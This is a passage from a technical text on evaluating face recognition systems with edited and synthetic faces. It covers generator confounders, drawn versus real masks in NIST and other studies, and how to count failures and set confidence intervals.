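β₁ estimates the effect of long hair while the beard and the other labelled attributes stay the same. The researchers used a logistic version of this formula because the error lies between 0 and 1. The estimate is reliable only if the formula fits the data reasonably well and includes every relevant attribute. The formula must also exclude attributes caused by the one being studied, because including them would hide part of its effect.

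Labelling beards mattered because the generator often gave men a beard when it lengthened their hair. Longer hair did not seem to make the classifiers mistake men for women, and the researchers think the beards are the likely reason. Entanglement can therefore hide a weakness as well as imitate one, and a tester who investigates only the violations will miss the hidden weaknesses.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found another confounder too late. When the generator turned dark-skinned men into women, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had labelled. This matters for the study's main conclusion. On real photographs of members of parliament, classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women, but on the synthetic faces skin colour had a negligible effect. The study attributes the difference to hair length, which correlates with skin colour in the real photographs. But earrings could have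 helped the classifiers recognise dark-skinned women as women in the synthetic images, which would also make the effect of skin colour look smaller.

Human labels are also the best way to find mutants that have lost their class or identity, within the limits of human judgement described above. Looking only for visible flaws is not enough. *RePair* (2026), which edits pictures to train image search systems, classified 42 edits that had not clearly passed its checks. In 21 of them the editor had rebuilt the scene, in 20 it had not properly made the requested change, and only one had a visible artefact. The researchers had already chosen the best of three candidates for each edit, which probably removed most of those with visible artefacts.

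### Why agreement between systems is not proof

A tester can also give the same mutant to several recognisers. If only one rejects it, a likely explanation is a peculiarity of that network, which could be a sensitivity to the generator's artefacts. Rejection by all of them doesn't show that glasses are a general problem for face recognition, because they all received the same file. If the editor lengthened Ana's nose, they may all be reacting correctly to that change. They may also share a sensitivity to patterns that people can't see.

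An experiment by Colbois and colleagues illustrates the danger. They tested six recognisers on 64 real people from Multi-PIE and on 64 synthetic people with matching variations. In one test, each recogniser compared a neutral face with the same person smiling, screaming, squinting or showing another expression. The table gives the false non-match rates at a false match rate of 0.1%.

| System | Real photographs | Synthetic faces |
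|---|---|---|
| Gabor graph (an older method without a neural network) | 46% | 46% |
| LGBPHS (another older method) | 42% | 38% |
| ArcFace, original | 30% | 25% |
| ArcFace, retrained on another dataset | 16% | 44% |
| Inception-ResNet v1 | 14% | 50% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 15% | 45% |

The last three networks were the three best systems on real photographs, but someone who tested only those three on the synthetic faces would see that their results agreed closely and conclude that the networks had serious trouble with expressions.

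Colbois and colleagues think the main cause is that the synthetic people look too much like each other. With more lookalikes, keeping the same false match rate requires a stricter threshold, which causes more false non-matches. The gap between the average mated and non-mated scores was about 30% narrower on synthetic faces for the three networks, but only 3% narrower for the original ArcFace. The expression edits may also have been slightly too strong, because average mated scores fell for all four neural networks. But the original ArcFace's score fell by 22%, the same as Inception-ResNet v2's, and it still made fewer errors than on real photographs.

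Matched real photographs are the strongest control because they involve no generator, but they have to be a fair sample. Nair and colleagues compared 34 unedited photographs of people in glasses or hats with 515 of people without them, and the average similarity to other pictures of the same person was 96.8% in both groups. When four of the editors added glasses and hats to CelebA photographs, similarity fell by 25% to 34% on average over the series of edits. This comparison does not establish that real accessories are harmless or that the editors caused the whole drop, because the researchers had already discarded every photograph that scored 95% or less, including any in which glasses had confused the recogniser.

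### Liang and colleagues' experiment

Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, extended the method of synthetic faces and human labels from classifying single faces to recognising people. Earlier studies had compared error rates between demographic groups using real photographs, but these groups may also differ in pose, lighting or age. Liang and colleagues wanted to estimate what race and gender themselves do to a recogniser's accuracy. Their procedure was as follows:

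1. They generated 1,000 random faces with EG3D, a GAN that gives direct control over the angle of the head, and selected 100 that were realistic and varied.
2. They edited each face into six "prototypes", a man and a woman who looked White, Black or East Asian. This gave 600 intended people.
3. They made 16 variations of each prototype, with four changes each to pose, lighting, age and expression, for a total of 10,200 images.
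4. They formed 12,000 pairs intended to show the same person and 36,000 intended to show two different people of the same race and gender.
5. Nine people judged each pair on a five-point scale from "likely same" to "likely different". The researchers dropped the two highest and two lowest answers and averaged the other five.

The researchers used this average, rather than the intention behind the edit, to decide whether a pair counted as mated. The 432,000 judgements therefore account for edits that changed a face's identity, at least where people can see the change. The design also avoids having to reconstruct a photograph, because the prototypes are themselves generated images. The researchers turned everything outside the head white and removed faces that people had rated as very unnatural.

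There are 12,000 mated pairs, although 16 variations for each of 600 prototypes should give 9,600. The difference is four pairs per prototype, which suggests that the researchers paired each prototype with itself once for each of the four attributes. Such pairs are trivially easy to match and would lower the false non-match rates, but by a similar amount in every group.

The three recognisers tested were one SphereFace model and two ArcFace models trained on different datasets. All three had their lowest error rates on White faces. When age varied, all three did worst on Black men, and when pose varied, one of the ArcFace models did much worse on Black women than on the other groups. Changes in pose and expression affected the recognisers more than changes in age and lighting.

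Liang and colleagues call these conclusions causal because they changed the attributes themselves instead of collecting photographs in which the attributes happened to differ. The main objection is that they may have changed other things too, and they acknowledge that their edits can introduce artefacts or alter other attributes, especially when several change at once. They also used labels from an automatic classifier to find the directions for race and gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues had generally avoided such labels, because correlations a classifier has learned can carry over into the edits.

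The generator could also have drawn some groups with less variety than others. If its Black faces resembled each other more closely than its White faces did, recognisers would make more false matches on them, and the result would look like racial bias in the recogniser. The human judgements were similar across the groups, which makes a large difference in variety less likely, but people might miss a small one. The researchers also repeated the analysis with the hair removed, in case similar hairstyles had influenced the results, and found similar trends. They did not have the same people judge pairs of real photographs, but suggest doing so next.

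The experiment is good evidence that the effect of these edits on the three recognisers differs between groups. Whether that difference can be attributed to race depends on how cleanly the generator separated race from everything else, which agreement between the recognisers can't show. *GANDiff FR* (2025), a later benchmark with the same aim, edits images directly with a diffusion model to avoid the artefacts of finding a latent list for each face. But it uses a face recogniser to enforce identity during generation, so it has the same circularity described earlier.

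## Whether results on altered faces hold for real photographs

The controls described so far can show that a generator's artefacts did not cause a violation, but they cannot show that real glasses would cause one. If a recogniser rejects 5% of faces with edited glasses, the operator of a passport gate still needs to know how often it will reject travellers wearing real ones.

The result could carry over to real photographs in three ways. The ranking of systems may be the same, so that the product that makes the fewest errors on edited glasses also makes the fewest on real ones. This is all a buyer needs to choose between products. The error rate may be the same, which matters to an operator deciding how many staff to put beside the gates. Or the system may reject the same people in real glasses as in edited ones. A developer relies on this when studying individual mutants to find out what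 went wrong.

A test on altered faces can rank systems correctly but get their error rates wrong, or get an error rate right but be wrong about which people the system rejects. In an invented example, system A rejects 5 of 100 people in real glasses and system B rejects 10. When the same people are shown in edited glasses, A rejects 15 and B rejects 30. The ranking is right, but both error rates are three times too high. If B had instead rejected 10 people in edited glasses, its error rate would be right, but they could be different people from the 10 it rejected in real glasses. If the two sets of rejections were unrelated, they would have only one person in common on average.

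### Four products on edited and real faces

Zhu and colleagues wanted to know whether results on mutants are valid for face recognition. They had four products compare the 2,600 AttGAN mutants with their 200 CelebA seeds. Three were online services from Tencent, Baidu and Face++, and the fourth was SeetaFace, which is open-source software.

The comparison used 2,600 unedited photographs from PubFig, 13 of each person. PubFig is a collection of internet pictures of about 200 people, and the pictures vary widely in pose, lighting and expression. The results list 12 scores per person, so one picture presumably served as the reference for the other 12.

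| Product | Mean score, mutants | Mean score, real photographs | No score, mutants | No score, real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 99.70 | 96.38 | 85 | 17 |
| Baidu | 94.75 | 84.50 | 20 | 3 |
| Face++ | 93.03 | 86.81 | 12 | 5 |
| SeetaFace | 80.32 | 63.57 | 143 | 8 |

The figures come from the appendix. The main text gives slightly different averages on mutants for Face++ (93.09) and SeetaFace (80.29). The two columns of mean scores have a correlation of 0.99, and Zhu and colleagues conclude from this that the results on mutants are valid.

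Every product scored lower on real photographs than on mutants, by between 3 points (Tencent) and 17 points (SeetaFace). SeetaFace's average narrowly passed the experiment's mark of 80 on mutants but clearly failed it on real photographs. Some of the gap is expected, because a mutant has the same pose and lighting as its seed.

The case for the same ranking is stronger but rests on only four systems. Baidu is ahead of Face++ on mutants and behind it on real photographs. The usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation,

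ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of systems and d is the difference between a system's two positions. Baidu and Face++ each move by one place, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Four systems can finish in 24 different orders, and four of these agree with a given order at least this well. Pure chance would therefore produce such a result one time in six.

The 0.99 is a Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Because it comes from only four points, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to almost 1. The result also depends heavily on SeetaFace, whose scores are far below the rest. Without SeetaFace, the correlation across the remaining three points is 0.91.

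A more basic objection is that the four products use different scales. A product whose scale runs high gets high averages on both sets, so it looks better on both even if it is not. This may account for some of the 0.99. Comparing error rates at thresholds with the same false match rate would have avoided this problem, but setting those thresholds requires pairs of different people, which the experiment does not have.

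The two sets also contain different people under different conditions. The mutants vary in hair, glasses and eyebrows, while the PubFig photographs vary in many other ways too, so agreement between the results cannot show that edited glasses affect a recogniser in the same way as real ones. The researchers could have run a closer test on CelebA by looking for people who appear both with and without glasses, since it has about twenty photographs per person and labels those that show glasses.

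The mutants were easier than real photographs by average score, but that average leaves out comparisons that returned no score. SeetaFace returned no score for 143 mutants and only 8 real photographs, which suggests the mutants were harder. It ran on the researchers' own computer, so most of the 143 cases were probably undetected faces rather than connection timeouts. Across the products, the correlation between the rates of missing scores on the two sets was only 0.49.

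Finally, the experiment has no independent evidence that the mutants are valid. Zhu and colleagues reason that the mutants must be close to the real images, and therefore valid, because the products gave them high similarity scores. This is the circularity described earlier, in which the systems under test are used to validate their own test images. The reasoning fails for SeetaFace, which gave faces with bushier eyebrows an average score of 67.93. Low scores can show that SeetaFace fails on these faces only if the mutants are valid, so their validity cannot depend on high scores. People would have to look at the images to judge whether they are valid.

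The results for each edit show which edits to check first. The report gives average scores for each edit but not the number of violations. SeetaFace averaged below 80 on six of the 13 edits: bushy eyebrows, the change of apparent gender, glasses, pale skin, moustache and youth. If its scores for each edit follow a bell curve, the averages and standard deviations imply that about 84% of the mutants with bushy eyebrows and 71% of those with glasses violated the rule, but only 2% or 3% of those with brown hair. These estimates are rough because scores cannot exceed 100. Violations were very rare for Tencent. Among the first 124 faces in its results, the only score below 80 is a 74 for a person AttGAN had made bald.

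Brown hair lowered the scores least, or tied for least, for all four products, but the edit that lowered them most varied. It was bushy eyebrows for Baidu and SeetaFace, glasses for Tencent, and the change of gender for Face++. It remains unknown whether real bushy eyebrows would lower SeetaFace's scores, because nobody sorted the PubFig photographs by eyebrows.

### Masks drawn on photographs

NIST's tests of face recognition on masked faces avoid several of these problems. Ngan and colleagues drew masks onto photographs digitally, set each algorithm's threshold on pairs of unmasked faces, and counted undetected faces as errors. In July 2020 they tested 89 algorithms on 6.2 million photographs of a million people. The developers had not expected NIST to test their algorithms on masked faces.

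Without masks, the most accurate algorithms rejected about 0.3% of mated pairs. With the largest mask, which hid around 70% of the face, the best rejected about 5%. Many others did far worse, including some that rejected less than 1% of unmasked faces but 20% to 50% of masked ones.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers drew the mask. For the median algorithm, the false non-match rate rose by a factor of about 10 when the mask left the nose bare, 25 when it covered the nose to a typical height, and 36 when it reached almost to the eyes. Masks as wide as the face generally caused about twice as many false non-matches as rounder ones. The table gives the rates for four of the algorithms, all with wide masks.

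| Algorithm | No mask | Blue, nose bare | Blue, typical height | Blue, near the eyes | Black, typical height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.4% | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Chinese University of Hong Kong | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.7% | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| Dahua | 0.4% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 20.3% | 11.9% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% | 69.7% | 74.0% |

Most algorithms made more errors with black masks than with light blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues do not know why. Dahua's made fewer errors with black masks. The four algorithms rank in the same order in every masked column, but their error rates depend on the colour and height of the mask. To predict the error rate at a real gate from drawn masks, a tester would have to know which masks travellers wear and how high they wear them.

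Results on NIST's drawn masks might not hold for photographs of people wearing real ones. NIST's software fitted each mask to the individual face, while a mass-produced mask fits some people badly. None of the drawn masks had patterns, logos or text. The researchers also added the masks after the pictures were taken, so the test could not include the way a camera responds to a mask. Many cameras adjust their exposure to the scene, and a dark mask could make them overexpose the skin around the eyes. Some cameras might also fail to focus on a masked face. Ngan and colleagues advise operators to measure their own algorithm on their own images of people wearing real masks.

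A follow-up report in November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), added 65 newer algorithms, for a total of 152. It found that the median false non-match rate on masked faces was about 25% lower for the newer algorithms than for the earlier ones. Some developers had cut their rates by as much as a factor of ten. In the best cases, masks still raised the rate from between 0.3% and 0.5% to between 2.4% and 5%.

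These improvements were measured on drawn masks, and NIST did not know how developers had achieved them. In July, NIST had published its method of drawing the masks, and anyone could use similar software to produce training images. An algorithm trained this way might learn to handle the flat patches of colour in drawn masks better than real cloth. The reports contain no photographs of people in real masks, so they do not show whether this happened.

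The November report also tested pairs in which both faces wore masks. At a fixed threshold, many algorithms rejected fewer mated pairs than when only one face was masked, but most also accepted 10 to 100 times as many pairs of different people. Two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept roughly the same false match rate in every combination. Some of the increase in the other algorithms' false matches may come from the drawn masks, which resemble one another more than real travelers' masks do.

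### The same people in real and drawn masks

NIST's results could be checked against a separate study of real masks, *The Effect of Wearing a Mask on Face Recognition Performance* (Damer, Grebe and colleagues, 2020), in which 24 people filmed themselves at home with and without their own masks. The table gives false non-match rates at a threshold that accepts at most 0.1% of non-mated pairs.

| System | No mask | Real mask | Masked images that gave no usable face |
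|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.0% | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| SphereFace | 0.2% | 50.0% | 4.8% |
| MegaMatcher (a commercial product from Neurotechnology) | 0.3% | 0.3% | 3.0% |

The error rates leave out the images in the last column. If they count as rejections, ArcFace's rate with masks is about 9.8%.

In NIST's July test, an algorithm from Neurotechnology rejected 34.5% of faces with a typical drawn mask. This rate is not directly comparable with the 0.3% for real masks, because NIST used a threshold a hundred times stricter and a different version of the software. NIST also compared border photographs with immigration portraits, whereas Damer and colleagues compared webcam videos from different days. The average score of MegaMatcher's mated pairs did fall sharply with masks, from 110.8 to 69.5, which would probably cause errors in a larger or harder test.

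A fair comparison needs the same people in both real and simulated masks. In a larger study, *Extended evaluation of the effect of real and simulated masks* (2021), Damer, Boutros and colleagues recorded 48 people on three days. They used pictures from the first day as references and compared pictures from the other two days with them. They drew blue masks on the unmasked frames using NIST's method, and tested ArcFace, SphereFace, the older network VGGFace, and a newer version of MegaMatcher.

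All four systems generally gave higher scores to mated pairs with a drawn mask than to mated pairs with a real one, while the scores of non-mated pairs hardly differed. The three academic networks therefore made fewer errors with drawn masks. MegaMatcher was a partial exception because, at thresholds that accept many non-mated pairs, it rejected more people in drawn masks than in real ones.

The kind of mask also affected whether an operator who expects travellers to wear masks should store a second reference photograph of each traveller wearing one. Damer and colleagues compared masked faces with unmasked references and with masked ones.

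| Systems | Effect of masking the reference too, real masks | Effect of masking the reference too, drawn masks |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, SphereFace, VGGFace | more errors | slightly fewer errors |
| MegaMatcher | fewer errors | more errors |

An operator who relied on drawn masks would have made the wrong choice with every system. Damer and colleagues suggest that the academic networks did better with drawn masks because the masks were practically identical, so only the visible part of the face differed. Real masks add more differences, since people may wear another mask on another day or put the same one on differently.

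The experiment's inconsistent lighting probably affects the size of the gap. The room's electric light was on in half of the videos with real masks, but off in the reference videos and the frames with drawn masks. In the 2020 study, turning on the light raised ArcFace's false non-match rate on masked faces from 3.8% to 6.6%. The light may therefore have caused some of ArcFace's extra errors with real masks, although SphereFace and MegaMatcher made slightly fewer errors with it on. The experiment also included only 48 people, and the ten frames from each video are nearly identical.

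A later experiment with different people and systems gives similar results. In Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Face masks and fake masks*, 60 volunteers supplied photographs of themselves with and without a mask, and software added a surgical mask to one of the unmasked pictures. The researchers tested 311 people, 136 of them "super-recognisers" with exceptional ability, and four algorithms. They measured how well each could tell matching from non-matching pairs:

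d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of matching pairs called "same", F is the share of non-matching pairs called "same", and z converts a share into standard deviations of a bell curve. Someone who calls 84% of matching pairs and 16% of non-matching pairs "same" has a d′ of about 2, and someone who guesses has a d′ of 0.

People's d′ averaged 2.45 without masks, 2.05 with drawn masks and 1.90 with real ones, so drawn masks reproduced about 70% of the drop seen with real masks. All four algorithms also did worse with real masks than with drawn ones, but their order stayed the same, with two newer research algorithms ahead of ArcFace and FaceNet. This is evidence that drawn and real masks give the same ranking, though these four algorithms differ so much in quality that almost any reasonable test would put them in this order.

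The real masks covered 48% of the face on average and the drawn ones 39%. Ritchie and colleagues doubt that size explains the difference, because people were no less accurate on the pairs with larger masks. But they did not repeat this check for the algorithms, and NIST's results suggest that algorithms are sensitive to coverage, so part of the algorithms' gap might disappear if the software drew larger masks. The picture with a real mask was also a separate photograph, so its pose and lighting may have differed from those of the picture with the drawn mask.

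The same research group had earlier run one study with real masks and another with drawn masks, using different photographs in each. Real masks lowered d′ from 1.10 to 1.03, while drawn masks lowered it from 2.74 to 1.80. Comparing these studies suggested that drawn masks impaired performance more, but the researchers found the opposite when they used the same people for both kinds of mask. Zhu and colleagues' comparison of CelebA mutants with PubFig photographs has the same weakness, because the two sets come from different photographs.

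Tests with drawn masks therefore correctly show that masks cause more rejections, and they seem to separate very good systems from poor ones. They tend to underestimate the error rate with real masks, by an amount that depends on the system and on how the software draws the mask. The recognisers tested date from 2020 or shortly afterwards, with a few older ones, so the amount may differ for current products.

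### Rankings from generated faces

Four systems are too few to show whether a ranking carries over to real photographs. In July 2026, Borsukiewicz and colleagues published a much larger test of 24 recognition models on seven collections of real photographs and 12 of synthetic faces. They drew 3,000 mated and 3,000 non-mated pairs at random from each synthetic collection and compared the models' results on these pairs with those on the real collections.

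The synthetic collections contain generated people, not edited photographs of real ones. They use no seed or metamorphic relation, and two pictures count as the same person because the generator produced them as such. The study can show whether tests on artificial faces rank recognisers correctly, but not whether adding glasses to Ana's photograph is a good substitute for photographing her in glasses.

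The table gives each of six synthetic collections' rank correlation with the real collections, averaged over all seven real ones. The models are ranked first by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common. The next three columns rank them by false non-match rate at stricter thresholds, the last of which is just high enough to reject every non-mated pair. The final column gives the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from five of the real collections, where lower means more similar.

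| Synthetic collection | Equal error rate | FMR of 1% | FMR of 0.1% | No false matches | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MorphFace | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 32–64 |
| Vec2Face | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 52–92 |
| Digi2Real | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 93–137 |
| CemiFace | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 26–58 |
| SynMulti-PIE | −0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 122–182 |
| ControlFace10k | −0.38 | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.56 | 230–352 |

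MorphFace and Vec2Face rank the models almost as consistently as real collections do. Real collections also disagree with each other, since one may contain more turned heads and another larger age gaps. When the threshold allows no false matches, each real collection's average agreement with the other real ones is between 0.58 and 0.78, so MorphFace's 0.79 and Vec2Face's 0.77 are as good as a tester could expect.

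Agreement is weaker at that threshold because the threshold depends on a single pair, the two different people with the highest similarity score. Even an FMR of 0.1% allows only three of the 3,000 non-mated pairs to score above the threshold, so the study has too few pairs to show how well rankings agree at the much stricter thresholds used at passport gates.

ControlFace10k ranks the models in roughly reverse order, although its creators designed it for evaluation. Its faces of different people are often so similar that recognisers cannot tell them apart. SynMulti-PIE, Colbois and colleagues' collection of StyleGAN2 faces, has a correlation close to zero. Its method is among the closest in the study to editing a seed. Its mated and non-mated scores overlap by nearly the same amount whether the model is good or bad. Some of its mated pairs seem too different for any model to match, and others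 too easy to be a challenge. These results are a further reason to distrust the high error rates that three good recognisers had on SynMulti-PIE's expressions.

SynMulti-PIE also shows that a high Pearson correlation doesn't guarantee a similar ranking of models. For the equal error rate, its average Pearson correlation with the real collections is 0.85, but its rank correlation is −0.10. This is probably because a few weak models do much worse than the rest on every collection, which would raise the Pearson correlation even if the order among the better models were close to random. SeetaFace may have similarly raised the correlation of 0.99 in the datamorphic experiment.

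A collection can have a low FID and still rank the models unreliably. CemiFace is statistically closer to the real photographs than MorphFace or Vec2Face but ranks the models much less reliably. Borsukiewicz and colleagues conclude that a low FID is necessary, because the collections with very high values all did badly, but not sufficient. A moderate FID may still be acceptable, since Digi2Real has a higher FID than CemiFace and agrees better with real collections on most measures. FID does not measure whether two pictures of one person differ as much as real pictures do, or whether different people look different enough, and recognisers depend on both.

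Error rates carried over less well than rankings. On average, a model's accuracy on MorphFace differed from its accuracy on a real collection by 3 percentage points. Its false non-match rate differed by 12 points at an FMR of 0.1%, and by 24 points at the threshold with no false matches. Vec2Face gave similar figures. An error of 12 points makes the estimate useless for a model that rejects 5% of real mated pairs. The difference also depended on the real collection. At an FMR of 0.1%, the false non-match rate on MorphFace differed by 6 points from the rate on a collection that pairs frontal faces with profiles and by 20 points from the rate on the easy Labeled Faces in the Wild, so no single collection could match both.

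The 24 models also vary widely in quality, from an old FaceNet to recent transformers, so they are easier to rank than the products on a buyer's shortlist. Seven of them were trained only on synthetic faces, some of which came from the generators behind Vec2Face and other collections in the test. These models may have had an advantage on images similar to their training data. A tester who wants to use MorphFace to choose between two good products therefore has less evidence than a correlation of 0.9 suggests.

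### Checking whether the same images fail

None of these studies reports whether failures on altered and real images involve the same people. Zhu and colleagues' two sets contain different people, and generated people have no real photographs. Damer and colleagues had the pictures needed for this comparison, as did Ritchie and colleagues, but the two studies compared overall scores and error rates.

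A company can check whether results on altered faces hold for its own product if it can photograph enough people. For example, it could photograph 200 employees with and without glasses, then use its image editor to add similar glasses to the pictures taken without them. The recogniser would then compare each version with an older photograph of the same person.

| | Rejected in edited glasses | Accepted in edited glasses |
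|---|---|---|
| Rejected in real glasses | 12 | 8 |
| Accepted in real glasses | 12 | 168 |

Of 200 people, the recogniser rejects 20 (10%) in real glasses and 24 (12%) in edited ones, so the error rates are close. But only 12 people are rejected in both, so the edited pictures miss 8 of the 20 real failures. If the two sets of rejections were unrelated, about two people would be in both (20 × 24 / 200 = 2.4), so the edited pictures clearly help predict who will have trouble at the gate. However, a developer who picks one of the 24 rejected edited pictures to study has an even chance of picking someone the recogniser accepts in real glasses.

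An overlap of 12 out of 20 may be close to the best possible, because two real photographs of the same person in glasses do not always both fail. The company can measure this by photographing everyone in glasses again on another day. If only 13 of the original 20 fail again, the edited pictures predict real failures almost as well as a new photograph does. If all 20 fail again, the editor fails to reproduce some effect that real glasses have on the image. With only 20 failures, the 95% confidence interval for 12 out of 20 runs from about 39% to 78%, so the company would need several hundred more people to distinguish a good editor from a mediocre one.

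## Counting failures and judging the strength of a test set

Testers often sum up an experiment in one percentage, but they don't all count the same thing. If a tester applies 13 edits to each of 200 faces, as Zhu and colleagues did, and the recogniser rejects 260 of the 2,600 mutants, the violation rate is 10%. If reviewers then find that 300 mutants no longer show the right person, and that 110 of those were among the rejections, 150 failures remain among 2,300 valid mutants. The true failure rate is then 6.5%, provided that none of the 150 comes from an editing artefact. The 300 invalid mutants have to come out of the denominator too, because dividing 150 by 2,600 would understate the rate at 5.8%.

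The 150 failures may have far fewer causes. If the recogniser crops the picture badly whenever glasses have a thick frame, that one fault might cause 100 of the failures. The operator of a passport gate mostly cares about the true failure rate, while the developer who has to repair the recogniser cares about the number of distinct faults. The violation rate mainly helps in planning how many images someone will have to check.

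### Searches that always find a failure

A violation rate provides little information about a system if the generator keeps altering an image until the system gets it wrong. Riccio and Tonella describe the images in their comparison as misclassified "by construction", because each tool ran with no limit on effort until it had produced the required number of errors. HyNeA reached 100% on ImageNet classes for a similar reason, as it adapts each image until the prediction changes. Weissl and colleagues call this figure the misclassification rate and treat a higher value as better, which makes sense when comparing generators.

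The percentage of faces for which a search finds a harmful edit does not help to compare recognisers. If the search succeeds for all 200 faces on two recognisers, both have a rate of 100%, even if one fails with ordinary reading glasses and the other only with lenses that cover half the face. A tester could separate them by the size of the smallest harmful edit, or by the number of faces on which the search succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, but neither figure estimates the failure rate at a passport gate.

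### A fixed test suite for face recognition

Another way to compare recognisers is to give them all the same difficult pictures. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems*, built such a collection, called RobFace. They want to estimate worst-case robustness:

robustness = P(there is no x′ with d(x, x′) < ε and h(x′) ≠ y)

Here x is a pair of face images, y is the correct answer ("same person" or "different people"), h is the recogniser, and d measures how far the altered pair x′ is from x. Robustness is the share of pairs for which no change within the limit ε makes the recogniser wrong. Testers usually estimate it by attacking every pair separately, which is slow and often requires access to the network's internals.

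RobFace replaces the attacks with images prepared in advance. It relies on the tendency of a change that fools one recogniser to fool others. The images are grouped by type of change, including small changes to pixel values, accessories such as glasses, and natural transformations such as lens distortion. For each group, an optimisation program selects a set of images on which the results of a sample of recognisers correlate strongly with their results under full attacks. Zhang and Sun then checked the suite on other recognisers, and report that its estimates agree with those of existing methods and that it is more than 200 times faster.

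The suite reports a separate result for each kind of change, such as glasses limited to 5% of the image or to 10%. Because nobody adapts the images to the system under test, a robust system can pass most of them. But the selection process favours images that reproduce the results of attacks, so the share that fails doesn't estimate how often the system makes errors in everyday use. A new recogniser whose weaknesses differ from those of existing ones might also look more robust than it is. Developers could train on the published images, so Zhang and Sun include an option to randomise the suite with a secret number.

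### Correcting the count

Mzoughi, Haj yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, complain that many studies generate failures without adequately considering the quality of the images. Correcting for it can change a result completely. In Riccio and Tonella's study, people accepted 90% of Sinvad's house numbers as valid, and 9% of those had kept their label:

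100 reported failures × 0.90 × 0.09 ≈ 8 true failures

On the same task, the calculation gives 61 true failures for DeepXplore, 48 for DLFuzz, 37 for Feature Perturbations and 5 for DeepJanus, although each tool reported 100 failures.

The estimate of eight for Sinvad assumes that the 26 images on which the two assessors disagreed resemble the rest. The total would be about six if none of them were true failures and about 32 if all of them were.

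A tester with thousands of mutants can check a random sample, but the sample has to include passes as well as violations. In the example with 2,600 mutants, reviewers might look at 100 of the 260 rejected mutants and find that 58 still show the right person. Of 100 accepted mutants, 92 do. The estimates are then

true failures = 260 × 0.58 ≈ 151

fair mutants = 151 + 2,340 × 0.92 ≈ 2,304

which gives a true failure rate of 6.5%, the same as reviewing everything. The uncertainty in the figure of 58 out of 100 alone means that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5.5% to 7.5%.

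Checking the passes can also reveal errors that a count of violations misses. If a mutant clearly shows someone else and the recogniser still accepts it as Ana, the recogniser has made a false match.

### Thirteen mutants of one face

The usual formula for a margin of error assumes the results are independent, but 13 mutants of one photograph share the same face, pose, lighting and camera. If the recogniser barely accepts Ana's seed photograph, many different edits may make it reject her. A second rejection of Ana therefore adds less information than a rejection of someone else would.

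To see how much less, write each result as 1 for a violation and 0 for a pass. Let σ² be the variance of a single result and ρ the correlation between two results from the same seed. The sum of m results from one seed contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

variance = (σ²/m) · [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the results were independent, the variance would be σ²/m. Dependence multiplies this variance by the factor in square brackets, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For 13 mutants per seed and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 7, so 2,600 mutants carry as much information as 2,600 / 7 ≈ 370 independent ones.

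The value 0.5 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. The table's last column gives the 95% margin of error for a violation rate of 10%.

| Correlation within a seed | Equivalent number of independent mutants | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,600 | ±1.2 points |
| 0.1 | 1,182 | ±1.7 points |
| 0.5 | 371 | ±3.1 points |
| 0.9 | 220 | ±4.0 points |
| 1 | 200 | ±4.2 points |

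Making more mutants from the same faces soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of edits to 200 faces would provide only as much information as 400 independent mutants. Applying the same 13 edits to 400 faces would provide as much as 743.

### Confidence intervals that resample seeds

A tester can avoid having to estimate the correlation by using the bootstrap, a method that imitates repeating the experiment:

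1. Draw 200 seeds at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it. Some seeds will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Take all 13 results for every seed drawn, and calculate the violation rate.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the rates. The middle 95% of them form the confidence interval.

Resampling has to draw each seed together with its 13 results. Drawing individual mutants would break up these groups and usually make the interval too narrow.

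Two recognisers can have the same violation rate and very different intervals. Suppose both reject 260 of the 2,600 mutants. The first rejects all 13 mutants of each of 20 people and none of the other 180 people's. The second rejects one mutant of each of 140 people and two of each of the other 60. Resampling gives an interval of about 6% to 14% for the first, because a new sample of 200 people might easily include 12 or 28 such people. For the second, it gives about 9.5% to 10.5%. The tester should also report how many people had at least one violation, which is 20 for the first recogniser and all 200 for the second.

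To compare the two on the same mutants, the tester calculates the difference between their rates in every resample. If several seeds show the same person, it is better to resample people than photographs. The method fails when there are no violations, because every resample then has a rate of zero. By the 3/N rule of thumb, finding no violations among 200 people is still compatible with 1.5% of people having one. The interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of seeds, and another editing program might give a different rate on the same 200 faces.

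### Grouping failures into faults

A programmer can trace many failures of an ordinary program to one faulty line, but a neural network has no such line. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, therefore group similar errors and treat each group as one fault:

1. They run the network on its training and test images and collect all the errors.
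2. Another network, VGG-16, describes each of these images by 512 features. The researchers add the correct class and the predicted class.
3. UMAP, a method for compressing long lists of numbers, shortens the descriptions while keeping similar images close together.
4. HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, finds dense groups and sets isolated images aside.

| Images | Network | Errors on training images | Errors on test images | Groups |
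|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-5 | 8,055 | 1,215 | 85 |
| Handwritten digits | LeNet-1 | 9,754 | 1,542 | 137 |
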